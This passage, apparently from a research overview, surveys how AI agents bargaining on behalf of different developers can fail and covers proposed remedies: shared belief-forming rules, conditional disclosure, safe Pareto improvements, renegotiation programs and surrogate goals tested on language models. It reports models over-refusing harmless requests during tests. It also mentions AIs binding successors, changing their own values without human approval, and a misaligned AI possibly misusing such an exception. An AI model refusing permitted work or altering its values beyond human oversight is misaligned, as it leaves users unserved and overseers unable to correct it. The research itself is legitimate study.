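Language models do not reliably maximise expected payoffs, so Kang instead models an agent that draws one hypothesis about its opponent at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and plays the best response to that hypothesis. This also leads to equilibrium if the agent draws from a finite list that includes the opponent's true strategy, and if observation eventually rules out every hypothesis that would give the agent different payoffs from the true one. The second condition rules out by assumption the difficulty in the ultimatum example, where two hypotheses fit all the data but call for different offers.

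A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the requirement is circular. Each agent's prior has to cover the other's strategy, which depends on the other's prior. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reviews several impossibility results and notes that earlier solutions covered only small classes of strategies. It constructs a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable priors over the class.

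The construction uses a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that programs can query about the behaviour of other programs and their own. The oracle selects one consistent set of beliefs, which is known to all the players. A computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but cannot determine how close its current approximation is. All the strategies in the class refer to the same oracle, so separately built agents would still need to share one, which presupposes some of the coordination that their developers lack.

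Kang's theorem also guarantees near-equilibrium play only after some finite time, which could be very long, while a dangerous threat may be made only once. Learning is a better solution for routine trade, where failed deals are frequent and do little harm. The theorem doesn't specify which equilibrium the agents will reach. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent mutual defection would satisfy it.

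Kang tested the theory on two copies of one small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games, with 20 runs for each setting. Agents that inferred their opponent's strategy and planned ahead always played some equilibrium action in rounds 190 to 200, as did simpler agents that predicted only the next move. Kang then added to each agent's prompt a specific cooperative pattern and a strong expectation that the other agent would follow it. The planning agents followed the pattern in at least 99.5% of the late rounds of every game, while the simpler agents never did. When the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy rewards, the planning agents still followed it 73% to 79% of the time.

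These results show that the model can carry out a cooperative plan when it already has favourable beliefs about its partner. The prompt determined which equilibrium to aim for, and both copies chose from the same list of strategies. The experiments therefore do not test whether agents from different developers would learn to cooperate.

### Agreeing on how to form beliefs

Agents with identical data can still reach different credences. Suppose both agents in the threat example know of 16 earlier cases in which a target refused, and the threatener carried out the threat in three. The raw frequency is 3/16, or about 0.19. Another standard method starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary case of each kind, and gives 4/18, or about 0.22. The threshold of 0.2 falls between these estimates. If the target uses the first method and the threatener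 assumes it uses the second, the threatener will commit to the threat and the target will refuse.

Clifton suggests that developers could agree on a *loss function*, a rule that scores how badly a credence fits the data. In high-stakes encounters, both agents would adopt the credence with the lowest score on the data that both have observed:

p* = arg min L(p, H),

where L is the loss function and H is the shared data. Both agents would then calculate the same number, and the threatener would know whether the target will give in. The developers could build the rest of their agents however they liked.

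Having the agents report their credences and act on the average would reward misreporting. Suppose both have a credence of 0.25. If they report honestly, the average is above the threshold of 0.2 and the target has to pay. If the target reports 0.05 instead, the average falls to 0.15 and it pays nothing. The threatener can respond by reporting 0.45, which brings the average back to 0.25. With both sides exaggerating, the reports would drift towards 0 and 1, and the average would be weak evidence of what either agent believed.

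A loss function avoids this because it uses shared data instead of reports, but the developers still must choose it. A developer that expects its agent to be the target will prefer a method that gives low credences, while a developer that expects its agent to make threats will prefer one that gives high credences. Clifton also leaves open how agents would decide whether to use such a mechanism in a particular encounter. He speculates that a threatener might want to use it if it thought the two sides' beliefs were likely enough to clash otherwise.

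*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes a broader approach, in which the agents agree on a whole model of their situation, including the payoffs and, where necessary, a common prior. Each agent reports its private model, then they combine the two models and apply an agreed rule to find a solution. If an agent has no explicit model, its developers might use transparency tools to extract one from its behaviour.

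Clifton demonstrates the idea with a game of Chicken in which each agent sees a slightly different, noisy version of the payoffs. By default, each agent plays its part in the equilibrium that seems to it to have the highest combined payoff. The noise sometimes leads them to choose different equilibria, so they collide a quarter of the time. With collaborative game specification, they average their reported payoffs and play the best equilibrium of the resulting game.

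Each agent can still distort its report in its own favour because the other cannot verify it. To discourage this, an agent refuses to cooperate if the other's report is too far from its own, and both return to their default behaviour. Honest reports can also differ by that much, so this deterrent sometimes prevents agreement even when neither agent has lied.

With this method, the agents might also agree on a wrong model, such as one that underestimates the chance of a false nuclear alarm, or on a model in which conflict is part of the equilibrium. Clifton concedes that the method does not escape the original problems. Developers would have to coordinate on training their agents to use it, and his analysis assumes that both train them on the same distribution of situations that the agents later face.

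### Revealing information under conditions

Agents might avoid some of these difficulties by proving their private information to each other, but an agent may be unable to prove one fact without exposing another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and Country 2 goes to war if its army is strong.

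Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 knows that the weak point is in one of two places. It would not attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Once the inspectors had found the right place, Country 1 would gain by attacking. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and war can follow even though inspections could have proved its strength.

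DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that can inspect the other players' devices before revealing anything. Country 2's device would admit the inspectors only if Country 1's device committed Country 1 to a suitable split and to leaving the weak point alone. If a player submits a different device, the others withhold their information and punish that player.

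They prove a folk theorem for these games. Any achievable set of payoffs can occur in equilibrium if every type of every player expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it and kept their information secret. These payoffs include efficient outcomes that players can't reach when they can only make unverified claims, because some types would gain by lying.

The theorem describes an upper limit on cooperation, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities. It also assumes a common prior. Each player chooses its device after learning its own type but before learning the others', so it still needs its prior to judge whether joining is worthwhile. There are also many equilibria, and the devices must be designed for the same one. Proof can also help a threatener. In the earlier example, a threatener that could prove its commitment would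 always get its 10, because the target would be certain to lose 50 if it refused.

Erdogan and colleagues tested what language models do with revealed information, with mixed results. In the auctions described earlier, revealing exact values and costs led to worse results than revealing rankings for all six mixed-model pairs, and for nine of the ten models when they played copies of themselves. The rankings alone were enough to match buyers and sellers almost perfectly, so the exact figures mainly encouraged tougher demands.

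Exact figures were more useful when there was little to divide. In a separate bargaining game, one buyer and one seller exchanged up to six messages about a price. They knew either each other's exact figures (full disclosure) or only whether a profitable price existed (partial disclosure). Erdogan and colleagues scored each result from 0 for no deal to 100 for an equal split. When the total gain was 15 or less, full disclosure raised the score of every mixed-model pair, by 7.7 to 77.7 points. An agent that does not know the other side's figure can easily miss the narrow range of acceptable prices. When the gain was above 35, full disclosure lowered the scores of the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 by 13.3 to 28.4 points, while the other three pairs improved slightly. These results come from only five combinations of cost and value for each size of gain.

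Reaching agreement more often did not always lead to fairer deals. When copies of Grok 4.7 bargained with each other, full disclosure raised their agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but the average score of their deals fell from 89 to 17. A seller that moved first captured 98.7% of the gain.

Who received the information also mattered. In another experiment, two agents with different goods negotiated an exchange, either directly or through a mediator. The mediator was a third copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the total gain, and either agent could reject its proposal. All four models tested did better in direct negotiation when the agents knew only each other's rankings. When the mediator had the exact values, its proposals came close to the maximum total gain.

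## Remedies and what they require

The remedies differ in how much developers must agree on beforehand, and Clifton distinguishes three levels of coordination. The most demanding is for developers to build a single agent together, which requires them to settle their differences first.

At the next level, each developer deploys its own agent, but the developers choose the agents jointly so that they form an equilibrium with a good result for everyone. The developers need to agree on a welfare function, on learning algorithms that maximise it, and on how the agents will punish a developer that deploys something else. Clifton thinks this much coordination may be unrealistic.

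The least demanding level covers only the most dangerous encounters. For these, developers agree on a rule for judging proposals, a method for forming beliefs about private information, and a punishment for refusing the deal that the rule ranks highest. Collaborative game specification could be part of this procedure.

No developer is publicly known to have adopted an arrangement at any of these levels. All three require competitors to accept a common standard, or at least a common procedure, even though their disagreement about standards caused the problem. Norm-adaptive agents need less agreement but can be exploited, and coordination-friendly definitions do not resolve conflicts of interest.

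### When commitments make things worse

Agents need credible commitments to enforce a deal, but commitments can also cause conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out how the Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to encourage cooperative commitments. It describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each needs some time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that these add up to 120%.

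An AI could instead promise to back down if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment, but the other can exploit this promise. If A will retreat from 60% whenever B has committed to more than 40%, B can commit to 70% and leave A with 30%. If A foresees this, it may prefer to make its demand unconditional, and B can reason the same way.

It is unclear how soon AI systems will be able to make commitments that others can check. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that separately trained systems may be at least as opaque to each other as human brains are. The systems could jointly build a far more powerful arbitrator to verify their intentions, or rely on chains of agents that already trust each other. An arbitrator might require more resources than the extra deals it makes possible are worth. An AI can bind its own successor without being able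 to inspect other systems, so AIs may be able to make commitments that cause conflict before they can make ones that prevent it.

### Improving the outcome without agreeing on what is fair

A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Suppose two countries would go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither gives up any bargaining power, and both avoid the destruction. They need to agree on the odds of victory, but not on who deserves the territory.

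Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) formally introduced safe Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. There, principals give their delegates goals that differ from the principals' own, which works only if each side can verify the goals of the other's delegate. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, use promises that outsiders can check afterwards, so courts or concern for reputation could enforce them. The players first promise what they will actually do after each combination of announced moves. They then play a *token game*, in which they only announce moves.

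*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. Its example, Chicken with Concede, is a game of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so in ordinary play it never concedes, even though conceding gives the highest total payoff.

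In the token game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and they reveal the slips at the same time. The table shows what they have promised to do in each case.

| Slips (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in ordinary play | What the players do instead | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 | 5, 3 |
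| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, which is never lower than v because no payoff in the original four outcomes is above 5. Halving every payoff and adding a constant also leaves the players' incentives unchanged. In both games, a player should dare only if it thinks the probability that the other will dare is below 1/6.

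The players can therefore accept the token game even if each is sure that the other will give way. With those beliefs, they could not agree to split the largest total equally, because each would give up an expected 5 for a certain 4. The argument assumes that players behave the same way in games with the same strategic structure. An agent that reacts to the size of the stakes might dare more readily when a clash loses it 2 instead of 9. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that players can transfer any amount of value to each other without loss.

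With payments, an SPI always exists if ordinary play cannot reach the highest total payoff in the game. In Chicken with Concede, that total is 8, and ordinary play reaches at most 6. If ordinary play can reach the highest total, an SPI exists only if some player meets three conditions. The player must get the same payoff in every reachable outcome with that total, that payoff must be the player's best or worst among all reachable outcomes, and the player must have at least one other possible payoff.

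If the players cannot pay each other but can promise to destroy some of their own gains, a two-player game has a structure-preserving SPI in two cases. In the first, ordinary play cannot reach any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the second, it can reach exactly one Pareto-optimal pair of payoffs, and that pair is the best reachable result for a player that could also have got a different one.

Ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, has no SPI based on payments between the players. They can still sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both slips read "dare". In that case they both swerve, earn 6 in total and pay the buyer 24, which leaves each with the usual −9. If each player dares with probability 1/6, the security is worth 2/3 on average, and the players share the price in advance. The method works in almost any game that is not purely competitive, but the buyer must not be able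 to influence how the players act, because the buyer profits from a clash.

To see how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. When players could only agree on a single outcome, 7.5% of the games had an SPI. The share rose to 9.0% with plain token games and 46.3% with token games that allowed payments. However, in 71% of the games where payments made an SPI possible, only one player could gain from it. The other would lose nothing by taking part but would have little reason to do so. Results from random payoffs also may not carry over to real negotiations.

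When both players can gain, they may disagree about which SPI to use. In Chicken with Concede, player 1 could propose a token game that adds 2 to its own payoff in every outcome and nothing to player 2's. Player 2 could propose the reverse. Both proposals are SPIs, but if each player insists on its own, they end up playing the original game. This *SPI selection problem* is a new bargaining problem. With payments, it arose in 8.4% of the random games.

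### Renegotiating after incompatible demands

Token games require the players to reach an agreement before play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) look for improvements that each player would choose individually. In their model, each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before acting.

In the Scheduling Game, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get nothing.

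A *renegotiation program* contains a default program that bargains as its owner originally intended. It works in three steps:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
2. It works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults.
3. If the defaults would clash and both programs accept the same improvement, it plays its part in that improvement. Otherwise it follows its default.

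For example, if the programs insist on slots 1 and 2 by default, they can fall back on slot 3. A player loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate, as long as others do not punish it for this.

The players could still propose different fallbacks. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The players must use the same rule, but they have no conflict of interest over which one, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under a different rule.

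DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, players are willing to use programs that together guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. This minimum is the player's payoff in its least preferred Pareto-optimal outcome, which is 1 in the Scheduling Game. To secure it, each player adds fallback outcomes to its set that are no worse for itself than the clash and that raise the other player's payoff no higher than the other player's minimum. The other player should therefore have no reason to become more stubborn to reach them. The guarantee cannot be higher in general, because some beliefs that fit the assumptions lead players to refuse anything better for the other side.

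This protection is most valuable when conflict is worse than surrender. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describe two nations dividing a territory worth 100, where each would lose 50 in a war. Under the guarantee, neither does worse than if it had handed over the whole territory. In the joint venture between the carmaker and the battery maker, the guarantee would achieve nothing, because a company gets zero whether the deal fails or it surrenders completely.

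A fallback can also encourage tougher demands. Without renegotiation, an assistant in the Scheduling Game that insists on its favourite slot may get nothing, while one that gives way to an insistent partner gets 1. If slot 3 is always the fallback, insisting never yields less than giving way. Two assistants that understand this may both insist every time and get a total of 2, when either favourite slot would give them 4. The token game for Chicken avoids this incentive because it halves both the gain from winning and the loss from a clash.

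The proof assumes that the other player will not respond to the added fallbacks in a way that hurts the player who offers them. In an update to their post, Macé and colleagues concede that this argument is "pretty questionable" for the programs as defined, a problem Lukas Finnveden pointed out. A possible repair is to offer the fallbacks only if the other player does not exploit them, but they express little confidence that this will work.

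According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, agents will join a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) only if doing so does not encourage others to demand more. The agenda proposes two tests for this. The first is met if an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI, and the second if it makes the same demands whether or not it expects its counterpart to take part. Which test agents would apply is still an open question.

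### Giving threats a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* needs the least agreement because one side can adopt it alone. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent leaves a local market. Bob can make the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as it does about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

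Alice has to believe the agent really cares about the burning. If both threats worked equally well, she would have no reason to prefer the harmless one, so Bob might make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. This could backfire if Alice does not understand the arrangement and threatens his business anyway.

It also matters when the agent adopts the surrogate goal. If it does so before settling its demands, it still has something to lose when it sets them. But if Bob fixes the demands first, knowing that only harmless threats will follow, he can ask for more without risk to himself.

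*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could treat ordinary threats and equally costly threats to burn money alike. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with one threat of each kind. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a directory listing and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn its own money. The models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers normally sampled 20 answers per threat to estimate how often the models gave in.

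They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which trains the model to answer both kinds of threat in the same way;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a money-burning threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and then answers the translation in a fresh context that does not mention surrogate goals;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

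Fine-tuning matched the original responses to ordinary threats most closely, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested, although only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. GPT-3.5 refused so many translation requests that the three-step procedure produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should not affect the agent when nobody is making a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues checked this with 1,216 scenarios in which money would burn for some other reason, such as a bush fire, and the agent could prevent it. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by about 1–5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when they did not.

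The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not affect GPT-4's results. The three-step procedure and fine-tuning had little or no effect on these tests. The three-step procedure therefore had the best balance between copying the response to threats and leaving other behaviour unchanged.

Oesterheld and colleagues published these results in April 2026, but the models are old. They did the fine-tuning in April 2024 on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They also had to write special prompts to get a useful baseline, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones. The experiments tested only the target, so they do not show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. Real threats may also be harder to translate. If the target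 could answer an advertising campaign with one of its own, it is unclear what the equivalent answer to burning money would be.

### Leaving the problem to more capable AI

People could leave the problem to future AI systems, which may be much better at bargaining and at designing remedies. In his 2021 overview of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research, Clifton accepted much of this argument. He agreed, for example, that people with well-aligned AI assistants will be better placed to work on the problem than people were in 2021.

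He gave five reasons to start early anyway. Early systems could lock in bad bargaining habits, and competition could leave no time to fix them. These two reasons apply even if alignment goes well. Alignment may also fail at an early stage, so that people never get trustworthy assistants to hand the problem to. Developers might jump straight to highly capable systems without first building a series of weaker helpers. Finally, knowing how much conflict can be prevented would help people judge what a world with many powerful AI systems would be like, including how long it might last and how much value failed bargaining would waste.

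Macé and colleagues add that a system could be capable enough to take over the world without being good at avoiding failed deals. Even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different priors. Greater intelligence would help them discover remedies, but it would not by itself make their demands compatible.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda says that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs by default. The main risk it describes is that AIs or their developers will rule SPIs out by mistake before anyone recognises their value. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans. Developers would have to write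 this exception very carefully, since a misaligned AI might misuse it.

This worry is a better answer to the objection than doubts about future AIs' intelligence, because even a brilliant negotiator may be unable to undo a commitment its predecessor made. The likelihood of such mistakes is uncertain. The agenda includes plans to test current models for reasoning that would rule out SPIs, though it predicts clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and leaves open how well the results will carry over to future systems. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, describes how these tests might work and asks for collaborators.

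The agenda's other two strands are preparing to use AI in the research itself and conceptual research, which includes a pitch to persuade AI companies to keep the option of SPIs open. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs and is building a benchmark to track their progress. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes "very limited capacity" as the bottleneck and announces a four-week online course for August to train more people.
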